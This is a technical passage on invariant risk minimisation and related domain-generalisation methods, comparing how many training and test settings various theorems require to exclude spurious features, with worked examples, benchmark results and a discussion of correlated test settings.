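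| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the prediction from the cause is the same in both settings. It is also much less accurate, with an average squared error of 10 in the first setting, against 0.9 for both variables together. (Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ here, because the spread of its errors differs between the settings. IRM requires only that the best prediction be the same.)

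Pooled training on X₂ alone gives it a coefficient of about 0.97. At that value the slope of the error is +0.62 in one setting and −0.62 in the other, so they add up to zero and pooled training stops. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they can't cancel.

For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the slope in a setting is zero when

a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b² = b²/σ².

The left side is the same in both settings, so b²/10 must equal b²/20, which is possible only if b is zero. Then a is either 1, the correct answer, or 0, which predicts nothing. Two settings are therefore enough to eliminate the effect. They would also be enough for ten such effects, each equal to Y plus its own unit noise, because b² would become a sum of ten squares.

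Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a general theorem for linear relations, which requires far more settings. Let d now be the number of input features and r the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. If the representation gives an invariant predictor in more than

d − r + d/r

training settings, it gives one in every possible setting. The theorem requires "linear general position", which roughly means that no setting merely repeats information from the others. Each added setting then removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions.

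For the example with X₁ and X₂, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires more than three settings where two are enough. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and a representation that keeps ten directions, it requires 853. "Invariant Risk Minimization" describes this requirement as pessimistic and reports that two settings were often enough in its experiments. On the coloured digits, IRM trained on two settings was 66.9% accurate in the setting where colour reverses, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't determine which r IRM will end up with, so developers can't work out the required number in advance.

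### A model with an exact threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues found an exact count by studying IRM in a simple model of the data:

1. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. The stable features follow a normal distribution with mean y × μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every setting.
3. The spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean y × μ_e and variance σ_e², and both μ_e and σ_e² vary between settings.
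4. Developers observe only a mixture of these features, much as a camera records pixels instead of animals.

Let d_s be the number of spurious features (d_e in the paper). If the mixture and the representation are both linear and there are more than d_s training settings, then, apart from exceptional cases, any useful representation that meets IRM's condition ignores the spurious features completely. If there are d_s settings or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some classifier meets the condition, uses spurious features, and has a lower error than the best classifier that uses only stable ones. A perfect search would therefore select a classifier that uses spurious features, even with unlimited data in every setting.

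The threshold comes from counting equations and unknowns. A linear representation can combine the spurious features into one number by giving them a list of weights, p. In setting e this number has mean y × (p·μ_e) and variance |p|²σ_e², and the best classifier multiplies it by 2(p·μ_e)/(|p|²σ_e²). The combination looks stable if this multiplier is the same in every training setting, which requires

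p·μ_e = a × σ_e²

for some constant a. If a is zero, the combination carries no information about the label and does no harm. Otherwise developers can rescale p so that a is 1. Each setting then contributes one linear equation, and each spurious feature contributes one unknown weight.

The equations have a solution when there are no more settings than spurious features and the means are linearly independent. With one more setting than spurious features, they generally have no solution. Adding cases from the same settings makes the estimates of μ_e and σ_e² more precise but doesn't add an equation.

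### The threshold with two spurious features

Suppose there are two spurious features with unit variance, and the two labels are equally common. The spurious means are (2, 0) in the first training setting and (0, 1) in the second. If a classifier combines the features using weights in the direction (1, 2), scaled to length 1, the combined feature has a mean of 2/√5, or about 0.89, in both settings. A classifier that uses only this combined feature is about 81% accurate in each.

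This classifier is invariant by IRM's condition. It would also look very good to a tester, because its accuracy is the same in both settings and so the estimated between-setting spread is zero.

If we add a stable feature that is 75% accurate on its own, IRM can combine it with the direction (1, 2), and the combination is 87% accurate in both training settings. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers in several other settings, where the stable feature alone would still be 75% accurate.

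| Spurious mean | Mean in the direction (1, 2) | Accuracy of the purely spurious classifier | Accuracy of the combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), training | 0.89 | 81% | 87% |
| (0, 1), training | 0.89 | 81% | 87% |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 81% | 87% |
| (4, −1) | 0.89 | 81% | 87% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.45 | 33% | 52% |

If the developers add the setting with mean (−1, 0) to the training data, only zero weights solve all three equations, so IRM has to drop both spurious features. Adding the setting with mean (1, 0.5) changes nothing, because that point lies halfway between the first two and its equation is the average of theirs. Adding the setting with mean (4, −1) also changes nothing. Although it is far from the first two and its second feature has reversed, it lies on the same straight line as they do.

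This is the main exception in the theorem. None of the means may be a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, three settings must not lie on one line, and in three dimensions, four settings must not lie on one plane. (The theorem also has a condition on the variances, which this example does not meet because all of them equal 1. Here the equations give the answer without it.)

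Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation, with three stable and six spurious features. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% in familiar settings. With fewer than six training settings, IRM performed much like ordinary training and failed badly when the researchers reversed the spurious means. With seven or more, it came close to the best stable classifier. With six, it occasionally succeeded. They think this is because only one false solution remains and the search can miss it.

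They also found that the search was unstable and often ended at the same solution as ordinary training unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. With enough settings, the stable classifier is the best solution, but training may still fail to find it.

A classifier with six spurious features needs seven settings, but a network that reads X-rays could easily use hundreds of spurious features. Medical researchers who pool earlier studies usually have fewer than ten studies. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the case with more settings than spurious features "perhaps unlikely".

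### Removing the directions that vary

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) replaces IRM's search with a direct calculation. Its first algorithm averages the inputs of the positive cases in each setting. The stable features contribute the same amount to every average, so any difference between two averages comes from spurious features. The algorithm finds all the directions in which the averages differ, removes them from the data, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

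In the two-feature example, the averages of the first two settings differ by (2, −1). Removing that direction leaves (1, 2), the false combination that IRM would use. A third setting with mean (−1, 0) adds the difference (3, 0), and the two differences together span the space of the two spurious features. If the third setting instead had mean (1, 0.5), it would add only (1, −0.5), which is parallel to the first difference.

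Since k settings give at most k − 1 independent differences, finding d_s directions takes d_s + 1 settings. IRM needs the same number, but this algorithm has no unstable search and needs no condition on the variances.

A classifier with more classes needs fewer settings. One that sorts images into ten kinds of animal has ten averages per setting, one for each kind, and the spurious features may shift each average differently. With c classes, k settings give up to c(k − 1) independent differences, so the number of settings needed is d_s/c, rounded up, plus 1. For 100 spurious features and ten classes, 11 settings are needed instead of 101.

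In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, having two classes doesn't halve the number of settings needed, because the two class averages are exact opposites and the second adds no information. Wang and colleagues' multi-class theorem assumes that the spurious means span the whole spurious space, which doesn't quite rule out this case. Suppose one class has means (2, 0) and (0, 1) in two settings, and the other class has their opposites. These means span the space, but the differences between settings lie along the same direction for both classes, so two settings are not enough. The argument works if the differences span the space.

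A third algorithm compares covariances, which describe how much the features vary and how they vary together. Among the positive cases in a setting, the covariance is a fixed part from the stable features plus σ_e² times a part from the spurious ones. Subtracting one setting from another cancels the stable part and leaves

(σ₁² − σ₂²) × (the spurious part).

This subtraction reveals every spurious direction at once, so the theorem requires only two settings, however many spurious features there are. The spurious variances must differ between the two settings. In the two-feature example, both variances are 1, so the subtraction gives zero and the algorithm learns nothing.

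The calculation also depends on the model's assumption that the variances of all spurious features change together. If only one changed, the subtraction would reveal only that feature. And if a stable feature varied more in one setting than in the other, the algorithm would wrongly remove it as spurious. Hospitals do differ in this way, as the highly selective haemorrhage trial illustrates.

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with five stable features, five spurious features and 10,000 cases per setting. As the theorems predict, the algorithm based on averages matched the ideal classifier when it had six or more settings, and the one based on covariances needed only two when the variances differed.

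They also applied both algorithms to features from trained neural networks, where the theorems don't hold. One dataset was Waterbirds, in which the background of a photo is a cue for the kind of bird. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 62.9% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. The algorithm based on averages raised this to 76.1%, and the one based on covariances raised it to 82.5%. But the researchers knew the cue and used it to define two settings, one with water backgrounds and one with land, so the settings differed mainly in the cue that the algorithms were supposed to remove. A developer who has data from two hospitals and doesn't know the cue can't define settings this way.

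### Using fresh settings in each round

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) needs few settings and does not rely on a single subtraction. In its version of the Gaussian model, each setting has its own partly random covariance matrix for the spurious features. Two spurious features may therefore be correlated in one setting and uncorrelated in the next, which gives an algorithm many more ways to detect them.

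Their algorithm takes the number of stable features as given and works in rounds:

1. Divide the training settings into small groups that don't overlap.
2. In the first group, find the largest collection of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across all the settings in the group. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with the surviving combinations and the next group, until only as many remain as there are stable features.

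The stable features match in every group, so they survive every round. Some spurious combinations also survive the first round, because the algorithm searches through so many that a few match by coincidence. The algorithm chose these without using the second group, so they are unlikely to match there too. If it reused the first group, they would match again, because it selected them for matching there. Developers keep test settings out of training for the same reason.

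With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Starting from d_s = 1,000, removing all of them therefore takes roughly ten rounds. If each round uses a fixed number of settings, the total is of order log d_s. Under the lemma behind the theorem, however, the number per round can also grow with log d_s, so the total may be closer to (log d_s)². The constants are unknown, so the theorem shows how the total grows but can't be used to calculate it.

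The older methods can still fail despite the extra variation between settings. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this model, IRM can accept a purely spurious feature with d_s settings or fewer. Pooled training can also fail, because in some cases any linear classifier that is accurate enough in all the training settings is no better than guessing once the spurious means reverse.

The appendix by Chen and colleagues contains an algorithm that needs only two settings. It subtracts one setting's covariance matrix from the other's and removes the directions in which they differ, which is essentially the method that Wang and colleagues later developed. Chen and colleagues call it "extremely brittle" and say that it relies on the data model and can't be extended to other situations. The subtraction works because the model assumes unlimited data and stable features whose covariance is exactly the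 same in both settings. Neither assumption holds in real data, so the difference between the matrices will contain some noise in every direction. The Waterbirds results show that the idea can still be useful, at least when the two settings are chosen to differ in a known cue.

Iterative matching is also hard to apply as the theorem describes it. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 3 stable and 32 spurious features, where it had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared when all used the same number of settings. They expected the matching stage to lose the information about the label on handwritten digits with an added strip of misleading noise, so for that data they tested a related method that matches features while training the classifier.

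With 12 training settings and a three-layer network, ordinary training reached 56.0% accuracy on the digits and IRM reached 56.1%. Matching features at the last layer alone gave 65.2%. Matching at every layer gave 75.5% when each layer used a fresh group of settings, and 77.9% when every layer used all the settings. The proof requires fresh settings, but they did not improve accuracy here. The researchers chose the tuning options by accuracy in the test settings, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

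### Comparing the counts

The table applies each theorem to the same case, with 100 spurious and 10 stable features.

| Method | Settings needed | In this case | What the count assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction, changing one variable at a time | one per variable, plus 1 | 111 | All variables measured, linear relations, normal noise |
| Invariant causal prediction, changing all the noise at once | 2 | 2 | The same, and the target's own noise stays fixed |
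| IRM, original theorem | more than d − r + d/r | 112 | Linear relations, r = 10, no redundant settings |
| IRM, Gaussian model | d_s + 1 | 101 | Linear mixture, spurious means in general position |
| Subspace recovery from averages | d_s + 1 | 101 | The same, with no condition on variances |
| Subspace recovery with ten classes | d_s/10, rounded up, plus 1 | 11 | Spurious features shift each class differently |
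| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | 2 | All spurious variances change, stable covariances don't |
| Iterative feature matching | order log d_s | about 7 rounds, several settings in each | Spurious covariances vary randomly, stable ones don't |

The number of settings needed ranges from 2 to 112 for the same number of features, depending on the method. Some methods need fewer settings because they compare more statistics from each one. But these methods can also fail in more ways, because every statistic they compare must stay exactly the same across settings for the stable features.

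All the theorems in the table assume linear relations, but most real classifiers are not linear. Developers also rarely know d_s, the number of independent directions in which spurious information can vary. It may be much larger than the number of cues a person would name. The network that recognised hospitals from their X-rays could do so from most regions of an image, so a single "hospital cue" may correspond to dozens of spurious features.

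Adding settings can also rule out useful features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each added setting makes the stability requirement stricter, and that the features that pass may omit useful information shared by only some settings. In the thrombosis studies, a history of cancer helped to predict a clot, but a method that accepts only fixed relations would have to discard it because the size of its effect varied.

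## Why the differences between settings matter more than their number

If a hundred hospitals all take X-rays after inserting a chest tube, comparing them gives a training method no more evidence against relying on the tube than a single hospital would. Two hospitals could be enough to provide that evidence if they take X-rays at different stages of treatment. The theorems on stable features specify a number of settings, but each also has a condition on how the settings differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the differences directly.

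### Measuring how much settings differ

In the main model of Zhou and colleagues, the target y is a number that depends on d_c stable features in the same way in every setting. Each of the d_s spurious features equals y times a slope, plus noise. Only the slopes change between settings, and μ_e is the list of slopes in setting e.

Their separation parameter, γ (gamma), measures how much the expected values of spurious features differ between settings when the stable features are the same. Each case has a largest such difference across all spurious features, and γ is the root mean square of these largest differences over all cases. In their main model, γ equals the largest difference between two settings in any one slope. If a spurious feature has a slope of 0.9 in one hospital and 0.3 in another, and no slope differs more, γ is 0.6.

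Because γ depends only on the feature that varies most, it can be large while other features, or combinations of features, don't vary at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore also define a matrix of differences,

F = sum over all pairs of settings e, f of (μ_e − μ_f)(μ_e − μ_f)ᵀ.

Suppose a classifier combines the spurious features with weights u. Then uᵀFu is the sum of the squared differences in that combination's slope over all pairs of settings. If the slope is the same in every setting, the sum is zero and comparing settings gives no reason to discard the combination. The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the settings differ, and it must equal d_s for every combination's slope to vary between settings.

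With k settings, the rank is at most k − 1. If we pick one setting as a reference and list how each of the others differs from it, we get k − 1 lists, and the difference between any two of the others is one list minus another. Thirty settings can therefore differ in at most 29 independent directions, which leaves at least 71 untested if there are 100 spurious features. With d_s spurious features, full rank takes at least d_s + 1 settings, the same number as the linear threshold for invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

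Neither having enough settings nor having a large γ guarantees full rank. In the previous section's two-feature example, adding a setting with mean (4, −1) raises γ from 2 to 4 but leaves the rank at 1, whereas adding one with mean (−1, 0) raises γ only to 3 but increases the rank to 2.

If the slopes are identical in all settings, γ is zero and all settings have the same joint distribution of features and target. Every set of features then looks stable, including those with spurious features, so comparing the settings cannot identify the stable features, however much data there is.

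When γ is small but not zero, the differences exist but are hard to tell from chance. The error in an estimated slope shrinks as 1/√n with n cases, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed in each of k settings is proportional to

d_c × d_s / (k × γ²).

Below about half this number, every method has a large error in the worst case, and above about twice this number, some method's error falls steadily. The number of settings appears in the formula only because each setting adds n cases. The total number of cases needed, kn, depends on γ and the number of features.

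The formula assumes that the settings vary in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to γ, which requires at least d_s + 1 settings. Zhou and colleagues correctly conclude that a few diverse settings can be more informative than many similar ones, but under this theorem "a few" still means more settings than there are spurious features. They note that fewer can be enough if the variation has a simpler structure.

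### Experiments that change the differences

Their synthetic data have such a structure. By default, four of the 20 features are stable, and there are four settings, far fewer than the 17 needed for full rank. But each feature is either entirely stable or entirely spurious, so an algorithm can check the features one at a time and doesn't need every combination of them to vary.

Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the stable features an algorithm found. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share rose from 0.20 to 1.0. Picking four of the 20 features at random would also give a share of 0.20. By the 1/γ² rule, this increase in γ should have the same effect as multiplying the number of cases by 36. In a separate comparison, raising the number of cases from 200 to 2,000 lifted the share from 0.70 to 1.0. The gain from γ is larger partly because it started from chance, so comparing the two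 gains doesn't show how much variety matters relative to sample size in general.

In another experiment, classifiers were trained on coloured digits, and the reliability of colour differed between training settings by a controlled amount. With no difference and 2,000 images, IRM was 83.5% accurate on new data. With a difference of 0.4 and only 1,000 images, it reached 90.0%. The accuracy of ordinary training rose from 82.0% to 88.5%.

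The table gives accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cue that a classifier gets wrong most often. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the label is blond hair and the cue is gender.

| Dataset and change | Ordinary training | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, γ from 0 to 0.8 | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | – |
| CelebA, cue strength from 0.9 to 0 | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
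| Waterbirds, cue strength from 0.9 to 0 | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

The differences between settings change only in the first row. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues use "diversity" to mean weakening the cue in the training data. At a strength of zero, the settings no longer share a link between cue and label, so even ordinary training gives a classifier little reason to rely on the cue. The improvement in those two rows is what one would expect from removing a bias, so it is weak evidence about the value of varied settings.

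The digit results are better evidence, though they don't fit the theory perfectly. With γ at zero, comparing settings should not help, yet IRM beat ordinary training by seven points on the worst group. Its penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by making the network less confident.

Grunenwald and colleagues widened the gap between two training settings while keeping the cue's average strength fixed, to separate the effect of variety from that of cue strength. With no gap, IRM reduces to ordinary training, and its accuracy in the new setting tended to rise as the gap widened. Across nine combinations of dataset and cue, IRM lost 2 to 12 points in the familiar settings and gained 7 to 58 when the cue reversed. Two settings were enough here, probably because the researchers planted a single cue. They also trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the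 result may not carry over to a fully trained network.

Studies can also keep the number of settings the same and change which one is added. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth setting to the original coloured-digit test. When the added setting linked colour to the label in the usual direction, accuracy in the worst setting stayed far below the median for the methods compared, but it came much closer when the link was reversed.

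Developers could in principle measure how varied their settings are before paying for more data. Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network and calculating how strongly each of its internal features correlates with the label in each setting. They estimate diversity as the range of that correlation across settings for the median feature. If the estimate is low, they advise collecting more varied settings before more cases. On the digits, the estimate was 0.45 with varied settings but still 0.12 when the true variation was zero, perhaps because measured correlations differ by chance. The estimate is also calculated one feature at a time, so it can't show that some combination of features never varies.

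### When the stable features are hard to compute

Even if the settings differ enough to determine the stable features, finding those features may take too long. In the synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as an exhaustive search over all sets of four features to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search was feasible there because there were only 4,845 such sets, but with 40 stable features among 200 there would be about 10^42, too many to search.

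Zhou and colleagues prove that finding the right features can be computationally hard even with only two settings, if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. They construct data in which the target depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many, and add one spurious feature whose slope differs between the settings. Exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of cases. Any fast algorithm that found it, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve the sparse-recovery problem.

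Finding the hidden combination is hard, and it would be just as hard in a single setting with no spurious feature. The spurious feature is easy to detect because its correlation with the target changes from setting to setting. The theorem therefore shows that varying the settings doesn't make an already hard prediction problem easy, but it doesn't show that spurious features are hard to remove. Zhou and colleagues also say that their hardness assumption doesn't follow directly from the better-known conjectures that motivate it.

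*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables predicts the target with the same nonzero coefficients in two settings, even when developers know exactly how all the variables vary together in each. This means no fast algorithm can answer the question in every case unless P = NP, which most experts think is false. The problem stays hard even when the settings differ enough to determine the stable variables uniquely.

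Both results concern the worst case. The second proof uses data that encode logic puzzles, and hospital records presumably don't encode such puzzles. Both papers also describe conditions under which fast methods work.

### When a stable relation is the wrong target

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two settings contain all the information needed, but the practical version of IRM still fails. The example reduces the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every setting. Colour disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training setting, 25% in the other and 90% in the new setting.

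Apart from always predicting zero, only one predictor satisfies the ideal version of IRM, which the practical penalty approximates. This predictor outputs 0.8 or −0.8 depending on shape and ignores colour. Any two settings with different β are enough to single it out.

The practical version checks only whether scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the error. Let a be the output when shape and colour both point to the positive label, and b the output when shape points to it and colour doesn't. (For the opposite inputs, the outputs are −a and −b.) With squared error, the practical condition is

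a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides of the condition are linear in β, so a predictor that meets it at two values of β meets it at all of them. The four predictors that do are a = b = 0, a = b = 0.8, and two that use colour. The practical version picks the one with the lowest training error, which here has a = 0.96 and b = 0.29. The table gives half the mean squared error.

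| Method | Training, β = 20% | Training, β = 25% | New, β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Adding any number of training settings with β below 28% doesn't change which predictor the practical version picks. Adding one setting with β at 90% raises the average β to 45%, and the practical version then picks the predictor that ignores colour.

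The failure is in how confident the predictions are. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so all are 90% accurate even in the new setting. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem, but a doctor who relied on the predicted risks would be misled. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured this way, practical IRM did about as badly as ordinary training, whereas the calculation predicts that it would do worse.

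Their paper describes two further difficulties. First, a predictor can have a perfectly stable relation to the label and still score differently in different settings. In one example, two predictors are stable, but only the first has the same error everywhere. IRM selects the second if it does better in the training settings, although its worst error elsewhere is higher. Second, finite data are never exactly stable. In an example with three settings, changing the disagreement rates by half a percentage point or less left "always predict zero" as the only predictor that met the practical condition exactly.

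Nonlinear networks can fail more severely. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an example by drawing a ball around the mean of each training setting's spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of that setting's cases. Their classifier uses only stable features inside the balls and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier outside them. With 1,000 spurious features and a ball radius about a fifth larger than a case's typical distance from its mean, fewer than one training case in 10 trillion falls outside.

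IRM's penalty for this classifier is nearly zero because the classifier is almost identical to the ideal one on the training data. But in a setting whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every case falls outside the balls. If the cues also reverse strongly enough there, the classifier misclassifies about 97.5% of cases or more.

Each added setting rules out a direction in the linear case, but here it only adds another ball. The balls must nearly cover the space of possible means before the failure disappears. A ball in d dimensions has 1/2^d the volume of one twice as wide, so covering even the larger ball takes at least 2^d of the smaller ones. For 100 spurious features, that is about 10^30 settings.

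The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and that IRM can't distinguish it from the ideal one, but not that training would produce it. Such a classifier must recognise familiar settings, which real networks can do. In the pneumonia study, for example, the second network identified the hospital from the X-ray almost perfectly.

### What benchmarks show about comparing settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reported the DomainBed comparison of 45,900 networks, in which no specialised method reliably beat ordinary training. The paper also pointed out that only one of its seven datasets, the coloured digits, had settings that changed the relation between image and label. The settings in the other six mostly differed in how the images looked.

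That broad picture still held in 2025 and 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports averages across four DomainBed datasets of 59.8% for ordinary training and 52.2% for IRM. SAGM, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights matter little, averages 61.9%. Ordinary training with a different network design also averages 61.9%, so changing the network helped as much as changing the method.

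In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on data that combine, for example, video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. That fits their sentiment results, where the best method beat ordinary training by one point. On kitchen videos, however, the best method for each combination of inputs led by four to six points, and on motor faults the lead was eight points (78.2% against 69.9%).

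No method was consistently best. The one that did best on kitchen video with sound came last on motor faults, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to choose. All scored far below a network trained on the new setting itself, which recognised 99.9% of the motor faults.

The starting network matters too. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four points for a new method when the pretrained part of the network stays fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, ordinary training scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the new method 95.0%. They attribute the small differences to pretraining on similar photographs, which leaves little room for any method to improve.

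These results are compatible with the successes with planted cues. A method that compares settings can only discard a cue that varies between them, and discarding it only helps if the cue fails in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that in most popular benchmarks such cues don't fail. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a similar result for training settings, from a study that used IRM to judge whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the settings were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

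*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects evidence that pooled training is hard to beat, but proves that it is suboptimal when the relation between features and label differs between settings and the classifier has information about which setting a case comes from. Discarding whatever varies between settings would waste that information.

### Why a fresh test setting is worth more than a training one

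The following result is a derivation from the linear Gaussian model in the previous section and not a theorem from any of these papers. Suppose the two labels are equally common and all variances are 1. A finished linear classifier gives the stable features weights v and the spurious features weights u, adds everything up, and answers according to the sign. Let z be its accuracy expressed as a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% is 0 and 84% is 1. In setting e,

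z = (v·μ_c + u·μ_e) / √(|v|² + |u|²).

Here μ_c and μ_e are the means of the stable and spurious features for the positive label. Only u·μ_e changes between settings, so the classifier's accuracy varies only if it gives some weight to the spurious features.

Suppose we draw two settings that played no part in building the classifier. Its accuracy is the same in both only if u·(μ_1 − μ_2) is zero, which means that the difference between their cue means is at a right angle to u. If the cue means vary continuously in all directions, the chance of this is zero unless u is zero. With unlimited cases, two new settings are therefore enough to show whether a linear classifier relies on cues, even if there are thousands of cues.

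With few cases, the tester may miss the difference. If the two accuracies are 82% and 84%, the tester needs about 2,800 cases in each setting for the difference to reach two standard errors. However, the expected size of the difference doesn't shrink as the number of cues grows. If each cue's mean varies independently with standard deviation ω, u·μ_e has a standard deviation of ω|u| for any number of cues.

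Two settings are not enough to predict the score elsewhere. The formula for z has one unknown coefficient for each of the d_s spurious features, plus an unknown constant. Each tested setting gives one equation, so the tester needs d_s + 1 settings that differ in every cue direction. The tester also needs each setting's cue means, but can rarely get them. Without them, the tester can only treat the scores as a sample from the deployment population, as in the earlier calculations of prediction intervals and the share of settings that fail.

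The two-setting result fails if developers chose u using the same settings. With k training settings, the differences between them cover at most k − 1 directions. Training can confine the classifier's weight on cues to the remaining directions, as in the two-feature example. The classifier's accuracy is then identical in every training setting, even on new cases from those settings.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features and 50 training hospitals. The hospitals differ in at most 49 directions, so the classifier could rely on cues in at least 51 others without any visible effect. Training on one more hospital rules out one of those 51 directions. If that hospital is kept for testing instead, the classifier's accuracy there will almost certainly differ from its accuracy at the familiar hospitals when it relies on any of the 51, although the difference at a single hospital may be small.

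In real data, a difference in accuracy can also have harmless causes, such as a different mix of patients, so the tester has to investigate it before attributing it to a cue. A new setting can also expose the nonlinear classifier that switches its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, provided the setting differs enough from the training settings. A hospital that closely resembles one of the training settings probably would not.

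## Why similar test settings count for less

Suppose a company tests a spam filter on twenty datasets, and one language model wrote the spam in all of them. If the filter has learned to recognise that model's phrasing, it will score well on all twenty but may still miss spam from other sources. The earlier calculations of how many settings a tester needs assumed independent draws from the deployment population. These twenty settings all use spam from the same model, so each one after the first adds less information than an independent setting would.

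### How settings come to share causes

Labelled data are expensive, so people reuse what they have. Several datasets may share a template, a group of annotators with the same habits, a make of scanner or a larger source collection. Medical researchers sometimes test a model on later patients but keep the same team and a similar protocol. De Jong and colleagues describe this as the weakest form of external validation.

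An extreme case is RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark for programs that sort scanned pages into types such as letters and invoices. Its 400,000 pages all come from an archive of documents released in lawsuits against American tobacco companies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) surveys 34 papers that report scores on it. Of these, 23 test page classification only on RVL-CDIP, and another six add only a second dataset from the same archive. Three of the other five add old tax forms, on which the reported accuracies are 99.99% or higher, and two add private data that nobody else can check.

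The archive also supplies a cue. Identification codes from the litigation appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that used only features of these codes chose the right type out of 16 for 69% of pages. A leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. On documents from other sources, classifiers that use only the image lost 14 to 28 points, while text-based ones lost 3 to 4. (Another defect is that 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so many of them are not new even within the archive.)

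### The effective number of settings

Call a group of settings that share a cause a family. To see what a shared cause does to an average, suppose that the true scores in k settings each have standard deviation τ, and that every pair of scores has correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their sum has k terms of τ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρτ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

τ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

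Independent settings would give τ²/k, so the k correlated settings are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of settings. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish.

| Settings tested | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
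| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of settings never exceeds 1/ρ, however many the tester adds. With ρ = 0.3, twenty settings count as about three independent ones, and adding eighty more raises that number by about 0.25.

Usually only some of the settings are related. If k settings fall into families of m settings each, with correlation ρ within a family and none between families, the effective number of settings is k/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.6, 20 settings in four families of five count as about 5.9 independent settings. One setting from each family would already count as 4, so the other 16 add about two. Six settings from six different families would count for slightly more than all 20.

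### Why the scores also look too consistent

A shared cause also makes the tester underestimate τ. Each score in the first example is the sum of the population mean, a shared part with variance ρτ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)τ². The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. The standard deviation s that the tester calculates therefore estimates only √(1 − ρ) × τ.

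With k = 20, ρ = 0.3 and τ = 6 points, the tester will typically find an s of about 5 points, which makes the usual 95% prediction interval the average plus or minus 10.8 points. If the filter then receives spam from other authors, the shared part takes a new value and the forecast error has variance τ²(1 + 1/3.0). The interval should therefore have been plus or minus 14.5 points. The calculated interval is about a quarter too narrow and covers 86% of new settings instead of 95%.

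If the same language model writes all the spam the filter ever receives, the shared part is the same in the tested settings and the new ones, so it cancels. Only the separate part remains, with variance (1 − ρ)τ²(1 + 1/k), which is what the usual interval estimates. The interval is then correct, even though the twenty datasets are as alike as before.

Correlation between settings is therefore harmful only relative to a stated deployment population. A tester who calls datasets correlated is imagining a wider population in which their shared cause could have been different. *GYROval* cites a similar result by Abadie and colleagues, who found that the need for a correction depends on how the groups were sampled as well as on whether their members are correlated.

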